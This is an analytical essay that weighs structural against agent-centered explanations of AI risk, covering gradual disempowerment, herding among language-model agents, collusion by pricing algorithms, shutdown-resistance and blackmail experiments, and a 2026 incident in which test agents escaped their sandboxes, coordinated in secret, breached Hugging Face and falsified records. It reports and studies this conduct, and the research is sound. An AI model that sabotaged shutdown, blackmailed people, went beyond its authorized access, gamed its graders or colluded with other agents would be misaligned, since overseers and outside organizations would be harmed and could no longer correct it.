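However, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp used surveys from 1990 to argue that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. In a reply to another theorist's formal model, he wrote that such surveys reveal far more about protesters' attitudes than a model with unrealistic assumptions. Revolts also do not always spread once they begin. In Paris in June 1848, according to History News Network, the army kept its discipline and volunteers came by train from the provinces to fight the rebels, so the country split into two camps instead of joining the winning side. Kuran's model has to explain why such cascades are rare as well as why they are possible, so *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used agent-based simulations to examine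 which conditions make them more or less likely.

Individualists did not foresee the revolutions of 1989 either, and Kuran predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise everyone. His theory is therefore no better than Skocpol's at predicting when they will happen, but it does more to explain why observers were so confident that the regimes would last. It also gives observers a reason not to treat an absence of protest as a sign of support for a regime.

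### Who acts in gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a structural argument about AI, and Elster would have demanded a mechanism here too. The paper argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves slowly and no system tries to seize power. Two things now keep these institutions roughly in line with human interests. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and the institutions need human work and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people completely. If machines do the work, the second influence disappears and the first weakens.

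*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) condenses the economic part into a causal chain: capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers, and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. This version includes no one who makes a decision. Kulveit and colleagues name more of the actors.

In the economy, each step has an actor with an ordinary motive. Managers replace workers with AI because competitors that do so can produce more cheaply. AI systems work without rest, can be copied for the cost of the computers, and have no legal minimum wage. Investors prefer companies that can grow in this way. Students and employers stop investing in skills for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI more necessary. Wages now account for about 60 percent of American output and consumer spending for about 70 percent, so if wages collapse, households can buy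 much less and companies have less reason to produce for them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that most economic activity might eventually serve purposes no human cares about, and that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy. But the income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, who are also people and can spend it on what they like. This could produce terrible inequality without disempowering everyone. To show that everyone would be disempowered, someone has to explain how the owners lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues propose that AI systems will make decisions too fast and in too much detail for owners to supervise, and that some systems may in effect own themselves.

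In culture, people turn to AI companions because they offer more patience and affection than most friends can, and publishers use AI because it is cheap. Kulveit and colleagues also use selection to explain cultural change. Ideas compete to spread, and so far a practice that badly harmed the communities that followed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can also pass ideas on, a harmful idea no longer depends on human followers to survive. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even a model from another company could then take on the role after a few lines of prompting.

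This is the kind of mechanism Cohen had in mind, because the character spread whether or not anyone wanted it to. But companies now usually adjust their public models so that the character does not appear, as reported by Kulveit and colleagues. This counts against their argument, because the companies had a reason to intervene and did.

Government officials adopt AI because it is efficient and does not take bribes, and because rival countries are adopting it. Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and have had to offer them something in return. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to one that lives on oil revenue and has less need of its citizens' consent. A ruler who no longer needs human police does not have to worry that they will refuse an order. In this account the ruler acts, and for a clear reason. The comparison with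 oil is suggestive, but Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, so the source of a government's income does not determine how it treats its citizens.

The most extreme version of the argument is open to Elster's criticism. Kulveit and colleagues write that states might become "self-serving entities" that pursue their own persistence and power rather than any human goal. If none of a state's officials has that aim, it is a purpose without a purposive actor. The claim could be repaired in either of the two ways Cohen described, each of which requires its own evidence. Officials might train AI administrators to protect the institution, and the administrators might keep doing so after the officials had lost control. Or states that ignored their citizens might defeat states that did not.

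### Whether owners, voters or loyal advisers would resist

The most direct objection is that people would see this coming and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as passive. He points out that English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers did so in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organizing. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union has stronger labor protections than the United States, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

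Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. People might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. A country that limited AI might fall behind those that did not. A government with AI surveillance might identify and stop a protest before it grew. Kulveit and colleagues do not treat the outcome as inevitable, and they propose taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight, and international agreements.

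Jedlička accepts that a government could suppress a revolt and come out stronger. He also cites Kuran, whose theory is useful to both sides. If people hide their opposition, a public that seems to accept its loss of influence may be close to revolt, so Kulveit and colleagues should not infer passivity from calm. But surveillance raises the punishment for speaking out early, and automated police would not change sides as the crowd grew. The citizen in the earlier example might then keep quiet even when 70 percent had joined, so Kuran's mechanism could fail for the reason Kulveit and colleagues give.

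Another objection is that the owners of capital would stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who answers that the English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Faster growth can speed up such a shift. Suppose companies that answer to no human owner hold 1 percent of all capital and reinvest everything they earn, while human owners spend 40 percent of their returns. Those companies would match the human owners in about 124 years if capital earns 10 percent a year, and in about 32 years if it earns 50 percent. But this calculation assumes that companies no person controls already exist, and somebody has to create the first ones or fail to stop them. The English case doesn't show how this would happen, because the entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocrats were human.

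Voters are in a better position than workers, because a vote does not lose its value when a machine can do the voter's job. A politician who wants to be re-elected still has to please voters who pay no taxes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections might continue while politicians depend on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is. They also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains power over them while they lose their power as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a real danger, but they do not explain why a majority would keep voting for governments that took its power away.

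Someone who expects technical alignment to succeed can also object that people will have AI advisers aligned with them that will warn them in time. Kulveit and colleagues deny that aligning each system with its user is enough, since every system may do what its user asks while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. An honest adviser would help if the drift comes from ignorance, but if it comes from competition, an adviser loyal to a manager may recommend that she automate before her rivals do, because that is her best choice. Advisers would then have to help rivals reach an agreement they could enforce, and Kulveit and colleagues do propose AI delegates and better bargaining tools.

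Much of the argument still holds when we ask who acts at each step, because managers, investors, lonely people and officials all have good reasons to adopt AI. The least supported steps are those in which people who still have money or votes can no longer use them.

### Producing collective failures from local rules

The demand for mechanisms can also guide experiments. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) study populations of AI agents in which one agent's output becomes another's input. They adopt what they call a mechanism-based form of methodological individualism, explaining population-level outcomes by the situations the agents face, the local rules they follow and the combined effect of their actions. Like Coleman, they treat structure as a cause, so the mechanism includes who can see whose messages, who acts first and what each agent remembers.

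Their method has five stages:

1. Choose a collective failure to study, such as collusion or the spread of a false belief.
2. State a precise hypothesis about the local rules and conditions that would be enough to produce it.
3. Build those conditions in a controlled population of agents and see whether the failure appears.
4. Use the same setting to test remedies, which may change either the models or the rules of interaction.
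5. Compare the results with data from systems in real use.

The third stage follows the modeler Joshua Epstein, who held that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have grown it in a simulation. A successful simulation shows that certain rules are sufficient to produce the pattern, but not that they produced it outside the simulation, since other rules might produce it too. Pierucci and colleagues recognize this and require evidence from real cases before they call an account adequate.

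They report one application, on herding, in which agents converge on the same items because of what other agents have done. Language-model agents browsed a feed of 48 news items and decided which to endorse. The program shuffled the items before every visit. Depending on the condition, the agents saw no endorsement counts, the real counts, or counts that the researchers had made up.

Position mattered far more than popularity. The agents chose almost exclusively from the first few items in the feed, even when items near the bottom had many endorsements. Among those first few, a visible endorsement made an item more likely to be chosen, but additional endorsements had no consistent effect. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that position determines which items an agent considers, and popularity then influences its choice among them. An attacker who controlled the ranking could therefore direct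 the attention of a whole population of agents without writing anything persuasive.

The experiment identifies only one ingredient of herding. If the feed's order is random on every visit, each of the 48 items has the same one in twelve chance of appearing among the first four, so agents that look only at the top will spread their endorsements about evenly over many visits. They would converge on the same items only if they all saw the same order or if the program moved popular items up.

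The evidence about deployed systems is weaker still. The experiment comes from an unpublished manuscript, and the paper does not name the models, give the number of agents, or report any statistical tests. The agents had no memory of earlier visits and did not talk to one another. Pierucci and colleagues report no field data for this experiment, so they have not carried out their own fifth stage.

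*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, soon found something different. It tested 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some populations saw no earlier recommendations, while others saw how many each song had received, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most recommended at the top.

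When agents saw no popularity counts, most models picked titles about equally often from all 48 positions, and only two showed a modest preference for the top. When agents saw counts on a randomly ordered list, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents had chosen independently. Sorting the list by popularity increased the effect in 12 of the 13 models. Visible popularity alone was enough to cause herding, which Pierucci and colleagues' account of position as the gatekeeper does not predict. The tasks differed, though, so both results may be right for their own settings. Hashemi and colleagues gave each agent a persona with musical tastes and required it to choose exactly four songs.

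The difference between the news feed and the songs might come from how much of a list the agents take in. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that narrow attention causes herding. If a thousand agents all attend to the same five, their agreement contains little more information than five opinions, and adding another thousand agents does not help. Wide attention restores the benefit of adding agents only if influence runs both ways and every agent has the same number of connections. Nobody has yet used this idea to explain this difference.

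Hashemi and colleagues also compared their agents with human volunteers in an older experiment on music downloads. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward the songs that people liked independently, while the AI populations showed no such consistent recovery. The comparison is rough because the humans heard real songs and could sample as many as they wanted. More capable models herded less, so newer models may do better on a task this simple. Each AI population ran on a single model, and its agents exchanged no messages and gained nothing by conforming. A company that lets agents from several developers negotiate with one another would change all of these conditions.

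## Whether the older disputes foretold what agent-centered models miss

If structural explanation is useful for AI safety, the people who used it should have foreseen some dangers that agent-centered models missed. Checking this requires a standard for what counts as foretelling, because almost any disaster resembles something described in earlier writing.

### What counts as foretelling

A warning foretells an event if it was made beforehand, was specific enough that events could prove it wrong, and differed from what the rival account would have predicted. The warning that companies in a race will cut corners barely meets the second condition, because some company is always cutting corners. The third condition matters because an event that both accounts would have predicted gives no reason to prefer either.

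A correct warning may also have arisen independently of the dispute between individualists and holists. A policy researcher could have taken it from sociology, but also from game theory or a conversation with an engineer.

Agent-centered models can miss a danger in three ways. The model may be unable to represent it, as the theorem of Turner and colleagues cannot represent two companies that respond to each other. A theorist may leave out a danger that the theory could include, as Carlsmith set aside harm from systems that do exactly what their owners intend. Or a theorist may include the danger but misjudge how likely it is. Only the first is a reason to use a different kind of model. The second requires a wider study, and the third requires better evidence.

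### The Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

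The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. It also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but had never classified her as a pedestrian, so the commentators who blamed the vision system were partly right.

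Arguments about power-seeking AI do not apply to this crash, because the car had no plans beyond the next stretch of road. It was reasonable to leave such cases out, since the arguments concern far more capable systems.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their explanation of the crash eleven months after it happened, so it was not a prediction. An older work of sociology, Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), comes closer to predicting it. Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that the managers followed NASA's rules and believed the risk was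 acceptable, and she denied that they had knowingly gambled with lives. Her explanation depends on what the damage meant to the people who examined it, so it fits Weber's kind of sociology.

A reader of Vaughan in 2017 might have expected trouble at a company testing cars on public roads under pressure to show progress. But Vaughan wrote about people who gradually stop seeing a danger, whereas Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe engineers who made a deliberate trade-off.

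The most specific warning came from inside Uber. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in its self-driving truck group, wrote to executives that the test cars were often in accidents and criticized how the company supervised its drivers. He had learned this from the company's incident records, without any theory of social structure.

### Safety pledges under competition

In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

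Several people had warned that something like this would happen. More than six years before Anthropic changed its policy, Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues wrote in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) that races between companies, and even more between countries, compromise safety measures and ethical standards. They credited the point to papers from 2018 and 2019, and called the race a systemic risk that arises from world politics and a competitive market with too little regulation. However, they did not say which safety measures would fail or under what conditions, so a company that kept its pledge for a decade would not have proved them wrong.

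In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI put a similar exception into its own safety framework in April 2025. Two companies with different leaders made much the same exception for the same reason, which is some evidence that their competitive position mattered more than their leaders' characters.

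Writers on the agent-centered side also saw the problem. Bostrom, with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, had modeled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team chooses how much care to take, a less careful team works faster, and the winner's carelessness determines the chance of disaster. More teams can make disaster more likely, and so can better information about the other teams' progress. Carlsmith also includes competition among the reasons people might release dangerous systems. The structural warning was therefore correct, but the best-known agent-centered writers shared it.

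A strong version of the structural view made a distinctive prediction, that no company can stop alone, and this prediction has done less well. After its agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the safety work caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. But OpenAI restarted that run two days later, and the pause had followed a public scandal that threatened the company's reputation and exposed it to legal trouble. The episode shows that a company can pause alone for a few weeks. A longer pause that lets rivals get ahead would be a harder test.

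On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these three measures, Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others to act. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment.

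The effect of such calls depends on what each company would do if the other slowed down. Suppose each of two companies gets 8 if both slow down and 4 if neither does, and a company that slows down alone gets 0. If a company that races ahead alone gets 10, racing is better whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and a call to slow down together will fail unless somebody can enforce it. If racing ahead alone yields only 6, perhaps because the company fears causing a disaster, each would rather slow down as long as the other does too. Evaluators inside both companies could then be enough, since they could confirm to each company that the other had slowed down. The companies' statements do not show which situation they are in, because calling for restraint is easy in both.

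### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Sellers who agree to keep prices high usually break the law, but the law is less clear if their software learns to keep prices high without instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello tested whether software would learn this by letting simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. In the basic version, two programs each chose among 15 prices in every period and could see only the prices from the period before. They began by trying prices at random and gradually shifted toward those that had brought more profit. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

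Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level. If the firms would earn 100 under competition and 150 as a monopoly, for example, profits of 140 count as a gain of 80 percent. With two firms, the gain was typically between 70 and 90 percent. It fell to about 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a program might have failed to learn that a lower price would win customers. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both returned to roughly their earlier prices. They had learned to punish price cuts. Suppose a firm earns 140 in each period at the high price. Undercutting its rival would earn it 180 once, but the punishment would then cut its profit to 100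 in each of the next five periods. The firm would gain 40 once and lose 40 five times, for a net loss of 160.

Nothing in this experiment malfunctioned, and each program served its owner well, but customers lost. The danger therefore falls outside Carlsmith's argument. Turner and colleagues' theorem cannot represent it either, because under the theorem's assumptions neither firm's price would respond to the other's. Calvano and colleagues' programs made the same simplification, each treating its rival as part of a fixed environment, yet they still learned to sustain high prices.

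In 2015, the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke gave an early and fairly specific warning that self-learning pricing programs might arrive at collusion without any human agreement. Others disagreed, including the economist Ulrich Schwalbe, who concluded from the research on machine learning in 2018 that coordination would be much harder for algorithms than legal scholars assumed. This case meets the conditions for foretelling better than the others do because informed people expected the opposite.

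However, the result supports the warning only under favorable conditions. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down, far longer than a real firm would let its software experiment with prices. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argued in 2022 that such slow and simple programs are a poor guide to what firms would use. Evidence from real markets is less direct but consistent with the experiment. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German gas stations and inferred from changes in pricing which ones had begun to use pricing software. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it.

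Language models do not need the long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) asked agents based on GPT-4 to set prices in a similar market, and the prices also settled above the competitive level. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high prices went. Pierucci and colleagues cite other experiments in which language-model agents competing over quantities learned to divide up markets. They also cite evidence that telling agents not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, but that outside enforcement while the agents are running can reduce collusion.

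Economists derived the danger from the theory of repeated games, a branch of rational choice theory. In these games, players who will meet again can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who stops cooperating. Economists thus foresaw what models of a single AI agent left out by applying the most individualist tools in social science to more than one agent.

### Models that resisted shutdown

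Omohundro predicted in 2008 that goal-seeking systems would try to protect themselves, and Bostrom repeated the prediction in 2014. In May 2025, Palisade Research reported an experiment in which language models worked through simple math problems. After the third, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for another problem. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. In another 100 runs, the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, and it still sabotaged the program in 7.

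A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model managed email for an invented firm. It learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the firm's, the models hardly ever misbehaved.

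These results fit the agent-centered prediction well. The prediction was more than fifteen years old, and it would have lost support if model after model had accepted shutdown. Structural theorists had made no competing forecast about what a single model would do when threatened with shutdown. Pierucci and colleagues class scheming by one model as a risk arising from the agent, its tools and its surroundings together, and treat it as separate from the interactions among agents that they study.

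But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated Palisade's experiment in 2025 and argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, because they were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. When the researchers told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. On this reading, the models were trying to follow instructions and had no wish to survive. Palisade later tested more models and clearer instructions, and some models still resisted. It also found that small changes in wording had a large effect, as did telling a model that it would never run again.

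A different objection to the blackmail scenario is that the researchers arranged the story so that the model had a strong motive, an obvious means, and few other ways to reach its goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it said it believed the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of the runs in which it said it was being tested. This makes it less likely that the model was only playing along with a story, though its statements may not reflect what it believed. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared such research with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1970s, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into what they saw.

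Training offers a rival explanation for the same behavior. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model may learn to get around whatever stands in the way, including a shutdown program. Alchian explained the survival of firms in a similar way. Omohundro's argument predicts that a system will resist because it works out that it cannot finish its task if switched off. The training explanation predicts resistance even from a system that never thinks about this. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving models tasks that would continue without them after a shutdown. A model that resists only to finish its task should then let the shutdown happen.

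Language models also learn from what people write about AI, including many stories and essays about machines that refuse to be switched off. Forecasts of this behavior may therefore have helped cause it. If so, Omohundro and Bostrom correctly predicted the behavior but were partly wrong about its cause.

### Breaches of outside organizations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed the attack mainly to an unreleased research model. In response, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations in six of those runs.

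These events fit each of the accounts discussed so far. An agent-centered theorist sees systems that, to reach a goal, went beyond what anyone had authorized. Someone who studies interaction sees a crowd of agents that drew one another in, and a sociologist of organizations sees companies that ignored warnings and left out precautions. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on OpenAI's findings, says the company blamed alignment as much as security.

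### Goals that led beyond the task

The agents at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was not part of their assignment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to pass anyway. They had already obtained the answers by cheating, but believed that a scoring program would check how they had done it. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how that program worked. The program did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

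The agents' goal was only to pass a test, but in pursuing it they collected credentials, computer access and other things that might be useful later, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued such capabilities for the group. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not people.

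Other parts of the record fit the theory less well. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. An agent that valued its own survival or success above all else would have refused. As in the earlier example of copies that calculate pi, the choice makes sense if an agent cares about a result no matter who achieves it. But many of the volunteers thought their own task was already lost or had little time left, so they were not giving up much.

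Anthropic drew a different conclusion about its own cases. Its models had been asked to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that helped run the tests. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That judgment is convenient for Anthropic, and the behavior of Claude Opus 4.7 undermines it. In four runs, the model recognized that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on.

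The other models behaved differently. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of it, while a newer research model realized that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Still, they suggest that the outcome depends on which model a company puts in that position, which supports studying individual agents.

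### Twelve hundred agents

OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized joint projects. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined it.

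The attack grew much as Granovetter's riot did. Only about a fifth of the agents on the message board were involved until one confirmed it had found a way into Hugging Face's data. Hundreds of others then stopped what they were doing and joined. Messages from other agents could also overcome an agent's doubts. In one case reported by OpenAI, an agent held back because it thought its next step would do unauthorized harm. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission.

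If the agent that founded the main message board had never run, another would very probably have taken its place. OpenAI had unknowingly erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the system that housed it. According to METR, agents had created a new one within a day of testing restarting, and about five hours later another agent, unaware of that new board, founded the one that became popular. The process was therefore robust to changes in which copy did what, much like the processes Critch described. But most of the copies ran on one unusually persistent model, and nobody knows whether a different model would have done the same.

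Interaction wasn't necessary for a breach either. Anthropic reports no cooperation among its agents, yet they got into three organizations. At OpenAI, interaction affected the size of the attack and how much the agents could achieve. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone.

Pierucci and colleagues published the closest dated warning in April 2026, three months before the attack. They wrote that an agent that would not deceive anyone by itself might join a coalition that does, and that developers could not find such dangers by testing models one at a time. This is fairly specific and differs from the usual story of one scheming machine. But they also thought that developers could prevent such harm by deciding who can see and address whom. OpenAI had decided that these agents should not communicate at all, but they found a way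 around this. To predict that, a theorist would have needed to consider the agents' goals as well as their rules.

The older theory of groups was worse at predicting what happened. Olson would have expected each agent to leave the risky work to others and enjoy the results, but METR looked for this kind of free riding and did not notice any.

The broad facts in METR's report match OpenAI's account, but its classification of the agents' motives is less certain. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove confidential details from the report. They relied on AI systems to read most of the transcripts, and they say those systems were often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders affected some drafting decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

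### Missed signals and missing safeguards

OpenAI had a chance to prevent the attack. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and allowed testing to resume. The leaders in charge of that response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed several such signs and failed to act on them. Even after the attack, OpenAI was slow to recognize its part. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the company learned it was responsible when it asked to have credentials revoked and found they already had been.

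The tests also ran without safeguards that OpenAI gave its paying customers. In a test devised after the attack, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning elsewhere, but not in the earlier tests. The tasks also put agents under unusual pressure. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

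The sociologist Charles Perrow offered one way to understand such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody anticipated, which he called interactive complexity, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for operators to work out what is happening, which he called tight coupling. An extra safety device may not help, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest.

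*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, applies Perrow's idea to the Hugging Face attack. This has some basis, because a shared internal service that let isolated agents install software also turned out to connect them, which its designers had not intended. But the weeks between the first signs and the attack left plenty of time to intervene, so the system was not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. His theory also concerns accidents that good management could not have prevented, whereas OpenAI describes several precautions it could have taken.

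FAI also draws a more optimistic lesson than Perrow did. It compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's program that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988 and led to the first emergency response team for computer security. On this view, an accident that people can study is worth having because it prepares them for deliberate attacks. Perrow thought society should redesign or abandon some of the technologies that produce such accidents.

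Vaughan's account fits part of the story better. People at OpenAI saw the agents break a rule, nothing terrible happened, and the work continued. In December 2025, Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, had recommended an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that applied Vaughan's concept to AI companies. Rehberger foretold the attitude but not the event, because he was writing about a different security problem, in which attackers hide instructions in text that a model reads. The published evidence mainly shows that one team's knowledge did not reach another, a problem that Vaughan also described at NASA and called structural secrecy. It does not show that OpenAI's staff discussed the violations and came to accept them, as NASA's engineers did.

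A more practical warning came from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes exercises IST ran in April and June 2025, in which participants responded to a loss of control at an imaginary AI company. In the exercises, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The warning meets the requirement of an early date and specifies what would fail, although IST is describing its own success.

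IST also found the same conditions at OpenAI, at Anthropic and in tests at the UK AI Security Institute: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. This supports a structural explanation, because the organizations and models differed. But the conditions were far from sufficient, as Anthropic's six runs were about one in every 23,500 of those in which its models could have reached the internet.

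### The objection from hindsight

In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an obscure nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each of several outcomes was. Those who had been told which outcome occurred rated it more likely than the others did, and were mostly unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Anyone who compares old theories with recent disasters is in the same position as the people who knew the outcome. The signs that OpenAI's team saw in May look unmistakable now, but judging the team fairly would require knowing how many similar reports turned out to be false alarms. Vaughan made this point about NASA, where signs of danger had seemed weak, mixed or routine to the people who received them.

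OpenAI's own estimate has the same weakness. The company says its current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But while investigating the attack, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to catch exactly this kind of behavior.

Matches can also arise because people issue many warnings. If a group of writers names 20 independent dangers and each has a one in ten chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 88 percent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe named nuclear escalation, cyberattacks between states, monopoly, lost jobs and lost privacy in a single article. A fair score would include the warnings that have not come true and allow for those that still might. The five cases here cannot provide such a score, because each is an event that occurred.

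The requirement that a forecast differ from its rival's gives some protection against this. Suppose that in 2023 a structural theorist had put the chance that a leading company would weaken a pledge to pause within three years at 90 percent, and an agent-centered writer who took competition seriously had put it at 60 percent. Once a company did so, someone who had thought the two equally reliable should favor the structural theorist only slightly, by 60 percent to 40. If, before 2020, one economist had given pricing programs a 70 percent chance of learning to collude in such an experiment and another had given them 10 percent, the same calculation would yield 88 percent for the first. These numbers are invented. The real authors gave none, which is the main reason their success is so hard to judge.

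The next breach could be a better test if people wrote down their expectations now. Someone who thinks the model was the main cause should expect breaches to become rare once developers train models to stop when a task is impossible, even if testing procedures stay the same. Someone who blames interaction between agents should expect single intrusions to continue but large coordinated ones to end where developers actually keep agents apart. Someone who blames the organizations should expect new models to cause similar breaches at any company that still tests them with safeguards off and nobody watching.
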